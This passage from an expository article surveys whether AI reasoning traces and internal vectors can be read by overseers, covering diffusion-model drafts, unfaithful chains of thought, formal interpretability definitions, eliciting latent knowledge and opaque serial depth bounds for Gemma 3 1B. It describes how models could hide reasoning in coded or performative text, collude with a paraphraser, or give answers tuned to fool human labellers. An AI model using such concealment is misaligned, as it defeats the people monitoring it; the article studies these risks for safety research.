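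Engels and colleagues base their case mainly on the experiments described earlier, in which the finished model performed just as well when its vectors were reduced to a few tokens. They say their argument is not conclusive. Calling a translated vector interpretable is more likely to make deceptive or opaque reasoning seem harmless than calling ordinary text interpretable. They also warn that the result depends on this model's design and training, and that a large amount of reinforcement learning for correct answers might make a future model's vectors much more opaque.

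Sheffield and colleagues argue that the vectors don't count as interpretable because pre-training never gave them a clear connection to anything people can understand. They call Engels and colleagues' work worthwhile but doubt that methods for reading a model's internal states can fully replace a written chain of thought. They also predict that such methods will work less well on larger models.

The two positions are partly compatible, because Engels and colleagues' experiments concern a particular finished model, while Redwood Research's proposal concerns a type of design. Under that proposal, a company could flag DiffusionGemma's design as concerning and then use similar experiments to argue that this version is safe to treat as readable. The company would need to repeat the experiments after any substantial new training, since training could change the vectors without changing the architecture.

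## Understanding the contents without understanding the reasoning

Suppose a text diffusion model's draft contains "The answer is 8" after one round of revision and "The answer is 7" after the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this example to show a limit of calling a node interpretable. Both drafts are in plain English, so anyone can tell from them that the model's best guess changed, but not why it changed.

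If the question was how many nights a guest stays from 3 to 10 March, the model may have switched from counting the eight dates to counting the seven nights. Or it may have had only a rough estimate until it subtracted 3 from 10. Either process would produce the same two drafts.

Engels and colleagues use *variable transparency* to mean whether people can understand snapshots of a model's computational state, and *algorithmic transparency* to mean whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. Most of the evidence considered so far concerns variable transparency, including the finding that DiffusionGemma performs just as well when its vectors are reduced to a few tokens. Process tests come closer to measuring algorithmic transparency, but they only check whether a solution method the testers already know appears in the text.

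### Reasoning tokens as a stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues argue in *State over Tokens* (2025) that the same gap exists in an ordinary chain of thought. They compare a language model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down what they will need in the next interval, such as a partial result, and leave out the mental arithmetic behind it.

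For a language model, the board is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and each run of the network starts from these alone. The activations a transformer stores from earlier positions don't change this, because the model could recompute them exactly from the tokens. Levy and colleagues therefore call the tokens a *state*. A state contains what a process needs to continue, unlike a log, which records what has happened. Many different processes can arrive at the same state.

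Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which turn up in many counting problems. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, using the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

The last number is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. Another rule for the same sequence multiplies $C_n$ by $2(2n+1)/(n+2)$ to get the next number, which here means multiplying 14 by 3. Both programs write the same list, so someone who understood every number in it still couldn't tell which rule had produced it. A third program might work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second of each pair, leaving 1, 5 and 42.

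Levy and colleagues use the term "misconception of completeness" for mistaking such a list for the computation itself. They distinguish this from a "misconception of shared meaning", which they illustrate with a program that writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program subtracts 10 from each number before using it and adds 10 to each result, so a reader who took the numbers at face value would misread all of them. This is a failure of variable transparency, the kind of problem the earlier tests are meant to detect. A reader can still mistake the list for the computation even when every number means what it appears to mean.

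These examples prove that a useful state need not be an explanation, but they don't show how often real chains of thought fail to be one. The evidence is too mixed to support Levy and colleagues' general claim that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. They leave open whether pre-training on human language makes models store their state in ways that reflect the computation. They also expect some tension between serving as state and serving as an explanation, since the most useful state for a model might be hard to read, and a clear narrative might leave out something the model needs.

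### Following DiffusionGemma's drafts

Engels and colleagues tried to reconstruct DiffusionGemma's reasoning by watching its predictions change from step to step. In one case, they asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to put its answer before its reasoning. By step 4 the most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the reasoning below the answer, including the square roots of the two endpoints, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. This is correct, since the squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784.

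The drafts suggest that the reasoning came before the final answer, although the finished text puts the answer first, which could make the reasoning look like a justification made up for a guess. The drafts don't explain the original 9. The model may have counted 400, which is itself a square, or made a rough estimate. The order is also only suggestive evidence that the reasoning caused the correction. A direct test would be to alter the reasoning partway through and check whether the answer changes.

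In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) ran experiments of this kind on three other diffusion models, Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA. When they gave a model new evidence and let it revise only its answer, the reasoning it had already written could bring back the old answer. When they let it revise its reasoning too, the answer followed the evidence, even evidence they had deliberately corrupted. Inserting coherent reasoning from another run also steered the answer. On a second set of questions with free-form answers, the effect stayed strong in LLaDA and iLLaDA but was negligible in Dream. So the written reasoning can strongly influence a diffusion model's answer, but how much depends on the model and the task. These experiments mainly show that one passage depends on another, which is far from a step-by-step account of the model's reasoning.

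Engels and colleagues saw cases in which DiffusionGemma settled on an answer before finishing its reasoning and then failed to correct it. This was common when a correction would have required moving all the later tokens.

At step 3 of the squares problem, the model also produced two candidate texts at once, giving roughly equal probability to one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit moves everything after it one place to the right. In a simplified example, the two candidates might be "There are 9 squares" and "There are 12 squares". The third position then holds a mixture of "9" and "1", and the fourth a mixture of "squares" and "2". Each token is readable, but the reader has to work out which ones belong together.

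That is easy when one candidate is a shifted copy of the other. It would be much harder if the candidates were two different plans, because the possible combinations would multiply as they do with blended tokens, and the separate probabilities at each position would not show which combinations mattered. Engels and colleagues call holding two candidates at once *sequence smearing* and find it somewhat concerning. They have seen the model use it only to handle spacing, and found no convincing evidence that the model holds two texts with quite different meanings.

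In a third case, the final text omitted a step that the model apparently needed. The model had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, writing "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. If the sequence were 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, the correct output would be 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. To get the 5, the model has to add 2 and 3, but the 3 must not appear in the output. DiffusionGemma often solved such problems by writing the 3 first, working out the later terms, and replacing the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had stabilised. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, could not do the task without a chain of thought. DiffusionGemma sometimes failed too, when "Gold" remained its second or third choice and never replaced the digit.

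Anyone who knows the rule can recover the missing 3 here. In a less artificial task, the replaced words might contain something a reader couldn't guess, such as an assumption about the user that the model had relied on. An overseer would need the intermediate drafts to find it, even if every draft was readable.

The saved drafts show the order in which the tokens settled. In a programming task, for instance, DiffusionGemma wrote the main loop before the variables that appear above it. Drafts can also provide evidence missing from an ordinary chain of thought. Engels and colleagues suggest that if a model settles on its answer in one round and takes many more to write the explanation, it probably reached the answer by some simpler route.

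But the order in which a model accepts tokens is often too coarse to show which tokens depended on which. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma accepted each token on 686 prompts. The model tended to work from left to right, but it accepted about 13 to 26 tokens at a time. For some kinds of text, up to 72% of token pairs arrived in the same batch, so those pairs had no order to observe. In structured data files, the order was close to random.

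### When a chain of thought shows the reasoning as well

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time and can't go back to change it. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a summary by Engels and colleagues of their own paper, explains that a reader therefore knows exactly what text the model had when it produced each token, and can make inferences about why that token came next. The summary rates DiffusionGemma as less algorithmically transparent than ordinary language models.

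The other advantage comes from the training data, where people who write out their reasoning usually include the steps that support the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that language models often imitate this, so a chain of thought can serve as an explanation as well as a state.

Sometimes researchers can confirm that a model uses its written steps in the way a person would. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model to do long multiplication with written working. In the working for 8493 × 7, the model carries a 2 from 3 × 7 = 21. When they changed the 2 to a 4, the result changed from 59,451 to 59,471. The tens digit went up by 2, as it should in long multiplication, so this is evidence about how the model uses the carry as well as what value it stores.

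In another problem, changing a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000 changed the next digit in the working but not the result. The model had apparently learned to copy the number when multiplying by 1, without using the working. The written steps look equally relevant in both problems, and only the intervention revealed the difference.

The method a model uses between one token and the next can also differ from the one it writes down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit, together giving 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the usual method of carrying the 1. That explanation is clear and would give the right answer, but it isn't how the model did the sum. Anthropic found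 a better match when Claude computed the square root of 0.64. Its activations contained the intermediate step it had written, the square root of 64. But when it had a hint about the answer to a harder problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there.

How early a model's answer can be predicted from its activations depends heavily on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict the model's final answer partway through its reasoning, and compared it with a monitor that judged from the text alone whether the model had settled on an answer. On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the monitor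 could. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together.

The mismatch is the average difference in how fast the two accuracies rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the benchmarks differed less, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. This fits the argument that models have to write down their reasoning only when a problem is too long to solve internally. On an easy question, text that reads like deliberation may come after the model's answer is effectively fixed.

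In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found many such mismatches in nine open models. They used the logit lens to estimate at each step whether the model had internally reached the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the logit-lens signal barely changed while the model kept writing out reasoning. In another 19.9%, the signal shifted sharply but the model neither reached nor abandoned an answer in the text.

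These figures probably overstate how misleading the texts are. The method counts a mismatch when a model has a likely answer and goes on to check it, even if the text openly describes the check. The method also tracks only the answer, so it can miss other useful work that a step does. Still, the figures are good evidence that a chain of thought often doesn't show when the model reached its answer.

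People who read the text have trouble seeing these problems. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, 80 people tried to identify which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. On questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared answer was right only 40% of the time. Individual participants were right 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% of the time for Qwen3-32B's, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement among readers about how the reasoning went is therefore weak evidence that they are right, at least for the easy mathematics problems in this test.

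### What the label allows a reader to say

If a node is interpretable, a reader can say what value the computation had at that point. Claims about how the value arose, or what the model did with it, need more evidence. The table applies this distinction to DiffusionGemma, assuming its drafts and vectors are interpretable.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the drafts it mentions |
|---|---|
| The most likely answer was 9 at step 4 and 8 at step 7 | None |
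| The answer changed because of the reasoning further down | Change that reasoning and see whether the answer follows |
| The model worked out later terms of the sequence from the 3 | Replace the 3 with another digit and see whether those terms change |
| The model never considered a two-digit answer | The drafts from every other round, including the less likely tokens |

The last claim would be false, although nothing in the finished text contradicts it. An overseer faces the same difficulty in ruling out that a model considered deceiving someone. A readable node with no sign of deception is evidence only about that node, so the overseer would have to examine the others too.

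Opaque serial depth has the same limitation. Even when it is low, people may be unable to work out what happened between one readable point and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that two designs can have similar depths even though only one lays out its reasoning in a form people can follow.

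## Why none of these criteria is a formal definition

Opaque serial depth depends on circuit depth, which has a mathematical definition, and on which nodes count as interpretable. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of interpretability, but so far, deciding whether a given node meets any of them still requires someone's judgement.

### Circuit depth needs no reader

Suppose one program adds 16 numbers one after another, which takes a chain of 15 additions. Another adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing after 4 rounds. Both programs compute the same function, and circuit depth is a property of the function, so it is the same for both and at most 4. Circuit depth doesn't depend on who reads the programs or why anyone wants the sum.

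The definition depends on some conventions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow a fixed list of elementary steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, while Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit values. Both also limit the size of the circuit, because a gigantic lookup table can compute any function at low depth. Sheffield and colleagues explain that complexity theorists doubt that making a circuit moderately larger would generally make it much shallower, so the limit can be very generous and its exact value hardly matters.

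Whether a node is interpretable depends on a translator, a reader and a purpose as well as on the node. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) gives an example in which the translator made the difference. The researchers had models that process both images and text judge which of two pictures was redder, and Moondream2 made the most mistakes. They then took the vectors from its image encoder and matched each picture to the nearest of several sample pictures sorted by redness, which gave a perfect ranking. The vectors represented redness well, but the model's own way of turning them into answers had not shown it.

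The best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A description of a chess opening may be clear to a chess player but useless to anyone else. Similarly, a rough description of a vector's themes may be enough to notice that a model is processing information about its grader, but guaranteeing that the model has no plan to cheat would require knowing nearly everything the vector contains.

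This difficulty is older than today's language models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that researchers were using "interpretability" to mean several different properties. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), defined it as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. Whether something meets this definition may depend on who is hearing the explanation.

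### Formal definitions since then

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make the person a mathematical object. Let $m$ be the function a model computes, $h$ the user's own way of reasoning, and $\tau$ a translation into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to this user if, for every input $x$,

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

That is, translating the model's result gives the same answer as translating the input and letting the user do the reasoning. In their example, every picture shows a zero or a one. The model receives two numbers, which the translation turns into "is a one" and "is red", and produces a third, which means "is even". For the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which translates to "even". A user who learns that the digit is not a one and not red also concludes that it is even.

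*Foundations of Interpretable Models* acknowledges that any function is interpretable in principle under this definition. Leaving the input untranslated and letting $h$ be an exact copy of $m$ makes the two sides identical. So someone has to decide which functions $h$ realistically describe a person. Checking the condition directly is also infeasible for all but tiny models, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels allows $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) inputs. The paper reduces the work by assuming that a few concepts capture everything relevant to the task.

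Even then, several translations may satisfy the condition. In one example, a variable named with the Latin word for "one" switches on for zeros. Translating this word as "zero" satisfies the condition, but a reader who translated the Latin literally would get every digit wrong. The paper concludes that choosing among the translations requires more information.

The definition also applies to a step of computation, while opaque serial depth requires deciding whether a value is interpretable. For a chain of thought, the user would have to predict what the model will compute from the text so far, and nobody can reliably predict every next token. The paper treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so a chain of thought would presumably count as partly interpretable, but there is no threshold for marking the node as interpretable.

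Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness without mentioning a reader. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations. By this standard, a printout of all the model's weights, with instructions for running them, would be a perfectly faithful explanation. They avoid this result by requiring explanations to be compressions that help people understand, and they point out that a zip file compresses data without obviously making it clearer. They treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

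They also adapt three conditions from Harding (2023) for saying that an activation represents some property, such as that the tea in a story is poisoned:

- A simple classifier can recover the property from the activation.
- Removing this information makes the model worse at its task.
- Inserting the information where it doesn't belong leads the model to make the corresponding mistake, here treating harmless tea as poisoned.

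These three conditions come closest to giving a definite answer about a particular node, because researchers can test all of them. But the tests show only whether the node's vector represents one property that a researcher has already thought of, and the vector may also represent many others.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* lets the definition vary with the reader, who could be an expert, a group of people or another AI. A researcher first states what counts as interpretable for that reader, then derives tests from these premises. For a reader with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, the premises are that concepts mean the same thing in the model as they do to the reader, that the model's output depends only on those concepts, and that the model combines them in ways the reader can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions would violate the last premise. Barbiero and colleagues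 compare choosing different premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which leads to a different geometry.

These tests can be used to score real models, sometimes with surprising results. One measures how much small changes to the input can alter a model's prediction without altering its explanation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the worst possible score). The chain of thought of Qwen2.5, an open language model, scored above 0.8, and Barbiero and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought explanations are not interpretable.

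This conflicts with the usual practice of counting written tokens as interpretable, but it mostly measures something else. A model working on a contract can look at the contract as well as its own notes, so its next token will depend on more than the notes, even if the notes are perfectly clear. A calculation of opaque serial depth would also treat the contract as interpretable, so this dependence would not count as hidden reasoning. A high score is a reason to look for other ways information reaches the answer, but it doesn't show that people can't read the text.

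The same test gave a better result for Steerling-8B, a language model built around a list of concepts. Barbiero and colleagues restricted the test to the about 33,000 concepts learned with supervision and found that each prediction depended almost entirely on around 500 of them. They acknowledge that 500 concepts are still hard for a person to inspect, but the model's predictions got worse when they allowed only 16. So even with a formal measure, someone has to decide how many concepts a reader can handle.

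### A translation into text always exists

For any node, some procedure can turn it into text without losing information, so a simpler definition that required only this would count every node as interpretable.

An activation in Gemma 3 1B consists of 1,152 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 18,432 bits. The vocabulary contains 262,144 tokens, or $2^{18}$, so one can number the tokens and let each stand for a different string of 18 bits. The number of tokens needed to write down the whole vector is

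$$\frac{1{,}152 \times 16}{18} = 1{,}024$$

A short program could convert the vector into these tokens and back without error. But the text might begin "harbour seven Ludwig of", and a reader couldn't tell from it what the vector represents. To find out whether the vector was about tea, they would have to decode the text, which would only give them back the original 1,152 numbers.

Requiring the text to be fluent makes the code longer but does not rule it out. A language model could write a story, using each bit of the vector to choose between two plausible next words. The story would be readable and about 18,432 tokens long. Anyone with the decoder could rebuild the vector from it exactly, for a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1, compared with only 0.6 to 0.8 for Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

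A length limit doesn't help much either if the text need not be fluent. Those autoencoders write up to 500 tokens. With each number rounded to 7 bits, the whole Gemma vector takes up 8,064 bits, which fit into 448 random-looking tokens. The vector rebuilt from those tokens would normally be far closer to the original than the autoencoder's reconstruction.

To exclude these codes, a definition would have to require that the words mean the same thing to the reader as they do in the translation, which is more or less what we were trying to define.

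### How powerful the translator may be

Another approach is to limit the translator so that it can report what a vector contains but can't add information. Research on *causal abstraction* shows how hard it is to choose this limit. Researchers in this field say a network implements an algorithm if they can find a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

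Most of this work uses linear maps, but the definition does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, the definition rules out almost nothing. Under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output.

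Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, even for networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, the task is to complete a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and then breaks off at "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently flexible map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random.

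A random network has not learned to track who gave what to whom, but it mostly scrambles the information in its input without destroying it. A powerful map can presumably unscramble the sentence, work out the order of the names, and produce an activation that leads the network to the right answer. In that case, the map performs most of the computation.

A verbalizer that adds its own knowledge to a description does much the same thing.

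Linear maps are much less prone to this. In the same experiment, their success rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. But even linear maps sometimes did better than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, which a linear map would miss.

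Testing the map on new examples is a partial safeguard. The flexible maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with entirely new names. Someone therefore has to decide how different the new examples should be.

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and they recommend deciding case by case. The choice matters because allowing a more powerful translator can change a node from opaque to interpretable. With circuit depth, by contrast, any generous limit on the circuit's size should give a similar answer.

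### No answer key for the contents

People could choose the best translator if they had an independent record of what the vector represents. They usually don't have one, so they train and test translators on questions whose answers they already know from elsewhere. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this can produce a translator that gives wrong answers when people most need correct ones.

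"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where they can be sure what happened, but they want to rely on it in complicated cases, where someone may have tampered with the camera without leaving any visible sign.

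At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal state into words, so if the predictor has computed that the camera will show a false picture, the reporter's answer includes that. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If the tampering would fool people, the human simulator's answer is that the diamond is safe.

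Both reporters give the same answers and get the same score when people know the truth about every training case, but the human simulator scores higher when people make mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 training videos fooled the people who labelled them, the human simulator would agree with all 1,000 labels and the direct translator with only 990.

The same thing could happen to a verbalizer trained on questions with known answers. Testers can reduce the risk by using facts that don't appear in the input, such as a word they have trained a model not to reveal. A verbalizer that names the word is probably reading it from the activations. But the testers have to know the word to check the answer, so they can't use this method to test a verbalizer on things nobody knows.

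Christiano and colleagues also looked for patterns in the answers that would expose a human simulator. Suppose the predictor correctly assigns a 49% chance of tampering to a harmless-looking action, while people would expect only 1%. The predictor and people both put the chance of a successful defence at 1%. After this action, the camera shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person who saw the diamond on camera would think tampering and a successful defence were about equally likely, but would almost never conclude that both had happened. The human simulator's answers would therefore make the two events look nearly mutually exclusive, while the direct translator would treat them as independent.

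Training could penalise this pattern. But Christiano and colleagues describe how a bad reporter could search for the patterns that might expose it and adjust its answers to hide them. They were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another, but admitted that this approach was still vague. Early the next year, their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

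This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of one plausible situation in which it fails, and they don't know which reporter ordinary training would find. Natural language autoencoders avoid part of the problem, because their main stage of training rewards reconstruction rather than agreement with people. But a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it and still be wrong about what the model uses it for, so successful reconstruction doesn't show that the description is correct either.

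### Three rules that are almost formal

It is hard to define what a reader understands, so one might prefer a rule that does not mention understanding. Sheffield and colleagues discuss three conditions that could at least partly replace their own definition.

The simplest criterion counts a node as interpretable if only a few bits pass through it at a time. This requires no knowledge of how developers trained the model, and it correctly excludes Coconut's vectors. But it includes the invented tokens of Abstract CoT, which have no human meaning. A model could also send an entire Gemma activation through such a node by writing the 1,024 tokens of the code above one at a time. And a strict limit would exclude a page of clear English if the model produced it in one step.

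Caching creates another loophole. A model could compute thousands of bits in one pass, store them, and release them one token at a time over the next several thousand passes, which would need almost no computation. Each pass would stay within the limit, even though the model had produced one large opaque output. Limiting how much the computation per token may vary would prevent this, but Sheffield and colleagues note that some applications, such as controlling a robot in real time, might need a lot of variation.

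They do see a practical argument for this rule. Designs like Coconut may start to outperform written reasoning at a smaller training scale than invented tokens do. If so, the rule would exclude the designs that companies are most likely to build, even though it classifies others wrongly.

A rule based on *gradients* would accept any node that training does not backpropagate through. Sheffield and colleagues include this condition in their definition, but it is much weaker on its own. Suppose a developer stores a model's activations, feeds them back in later, and trains the model to use them by reinforcement learning, without passing gradients through the stored vectors. The rule would count these vectors as interpretable, though nothing had made them easier to read. It might also miss new training methods that have the same effect as backpropagation.

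The rule can also be too strict. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an input on concepts that people have labelled, such as "red", and then computes its answer from the scores. If a developer trains both stages together, gradients flow through the scores, so they count as opaque under the rule even if they match people's labels very well. Some suspicion of these scores is reasonable, though, because information about the task can leak into them. For the language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues trained the second stage on the correct labels instead of the predicted scores, partly to prevent this leakage.

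The remaining rule would require a model to *behave the same after paraphrasing*. A code carried by the meaning of the text can survive paraphrasing, and so can hidden reasoning if the paraphraser doesn't intervene often enough. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model could reason in code for a while and then state its conclusion in plain words. A later paraphrase would destroy the coded steps but preserve the conclusion.

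Some readable text would fail the test because replacing its words with synonyms would disrupt the model's work. Writing a sonnet depends on the particular words that rhyme, and fixing a program depends on the exact variable names.

The rule is also less formal than it looks. A paraphrase is supposed to keep what a person would understand from the text and may change everything else, so applying the rule requires knowing what a person would understand. The choice of paraphraser matters too. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a weak language model might miss important content, while a copy of the model under test might collude with it.

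### Using a rule without a definition

People often manage with rules that are not definitions. Most countries set a minimum age for driving, although nobody has a formal definition of the maturity needed to drive safely. The rule is wrong about some teenagers, but it is easy to check and hard to manipulate.

Sheffield and colleagues defend their rule similarly. They call the depth based on natural-language-rooted nodes a good but imperfect proxy for how much hidden serial reasoning a model can do, and they accept misjudging some models to have a rule that people can apply before training.

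However, a model's design is much easier to change than a date of birth, and a company could benefit from a design that satisfies the wording of the rule while hiding the model's reasoning. The rule's ban on reinterpreting tokens guards against such designs, but applying it requires judgement, especially for new architectures. Sheffield and colleagues think people can apply it fairly and reliably, but suggest the limit on bits as a fallback if a nearly formal rule becomes necessary.

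Wrongly marking a node as interpretable can make a model that does long hidden reasoning look safe, so it makes sense to leave doubtful nodes unmarked when the result will inform a safety decision.

Even circuit depth may require some judgement. Its definition allows any circuit of reasonable size, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues worry that an unnatural circuit could make a model's depth look lower than it is in any practical sense. For real decisions, they suggest considering only circuits that experts judge to be natural or reasonable.

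## How the choice of nodes changes the depth estimate

Once people have decided which nodes are interpretable, calculating a bound on a model's opaque serial depth takes little more than addition. Repeating the calculation with different nodes marked as interpretable shows how much each disputed decision affects the bound. The effect ranges from almost none to a factor of a thousand.

### The formula and the search

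Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a function $f$, computed by a network with $S$ parameters, as

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ stands for any circuit that computes $f$ and whose size is at most polynomial in $S$, and $P$ for any path through that circuit from an input to an output. Let $I$ be the set of marked nodes, and let $f^u$ be the function that produces a marked node $u$ from the marked nodes before it. The opaque serial depth is then

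$$\max_{u \in I}\ \mathrm{Depth}(f^u)$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their upper bounds on the depth of the circuit formed by the network's own operations. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a function to a single number. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up.

The search starts at a marked node and works backwards through the values that feed into it. If $c(v)$ is the number of steps in the operation that produces $v$, the depth at $v$ is

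$$d(v) = c(v) + \max_{w \to v} \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w \text{ is marked} \\ d(w) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

The bound is the largest $d(u)$ over all marked nodes $u$. For a given circuit, marking another node can only lower this number or leave it unchanged.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

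- A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- A neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds the results, which takes 3 steps.

If only the input and output are marked, the bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The other rows of the table follow from the same three numbers.

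| Also marked | Unmarked stretches | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 |
| The whole first hidden layer | 2 and 7 | 7 |
| The whole second hidden layer | 6 and 3 | 6 |
| Both hidden layers | 2, 4 and 3 | 4 |
| One neuron in either layer | 9, through the other three neurons | 9 |

Marking one neuron doesn't change the depth estimate, because the longest path can go through any of its neighbours. Marking three of the four neurons in a layer lets the circuit add up the three marked values in advance, which saves one step, but the path through the fourth neuron is still 8 steps long. The opaque stretch gets substantially shorter only if the marked nodes cut every long path.

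This network also shows that an upper bound on depth can be far above the depth the definition gives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow any piecewise analytic function of a single number as one step. The network maps one number to one number, and its graph consists of straight segments, so the definition, read literally, gives the whole network a depth of 1. This shortcut isn't available for larger networks, because they take in many numbers, but experts might want to exclude such unnatural circuits.

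### Gemma 3 1B with different nodes marked

To estimate the depth of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a language model draft the calculation from the published code and then checked it themselves. They marked only the input and output tokens as interpretable.

Most of the depth comes from sums over long vectors. Each normalisation takes 17 steps, 11 to add up 1,152 numbers and 6 for operations on single numbers. In 22 of the 26 layers, attention covers at most the last 512 tokens and takes 71 steps. In the other four, it covers the whole text so far, up to 32,768 tokens, and takes 83 steps. Each layer also contains four normalisations, a small network that takes 28 steps, and two additions.

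| Part of the model | Steps each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up and scaling the embedding | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Layers with short-range attention | 169 | 22 | 3,718 |
| Layers with full attention | 181 | 4 | 724 |
| Final normalisation | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Scoring the vocabulary | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Whole model | | | 4,490 |

For a text of $T$ tokens, where $T$ is at least 512, the formula is

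$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps. Model size also matters less than one might expect. The largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, has a bound of 11,662, about 2.6 times as high.

The choice of nodes has a much larger effect on the depth estimate. Of the figures in the next table, only the 4,490 comes directly from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the others are calculated here from their figures for the parts. The *residual stream* is the running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its results.

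| Marked nodes | Longest opaque stretch | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens, including the chain of thought | The whole network | 4,490 |
| Those tokens and the residual stream halfway up, after layer 13 | Layers 14 to 26 and the output | 2,250 |
| Those tokens and the residual stream after every layer but the last | The last layer and the output | 198 |
| Those tokens and the residual stream after every layer | The embedding and the first layer | 188 |
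| The prompt and the answer, but not 1,000 tokens of reasoning between them | 1,000 runs of the network | About 4.5 million |

The 198 steps come from the last layer (169), the final normalisation (17) and the scoring of the vocabulary (12). If people can also read the last layer's output, the longest stretch is instead the embedding and the first layer, which together take 188 steps.

The last row could describe a model whose chain of thought had turned into a private code. It also roughly describes a model that feeds its top vector back in place of a token. Such a model skips the embedding lookup and vocabulary scoring on most steps, but these two operations account for less than 1% of the total.

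The same network with the same weights can therefore have a bound of 188 or 4.5 million, depending only on what people are judged able to understand.

### Marks that leave a way around

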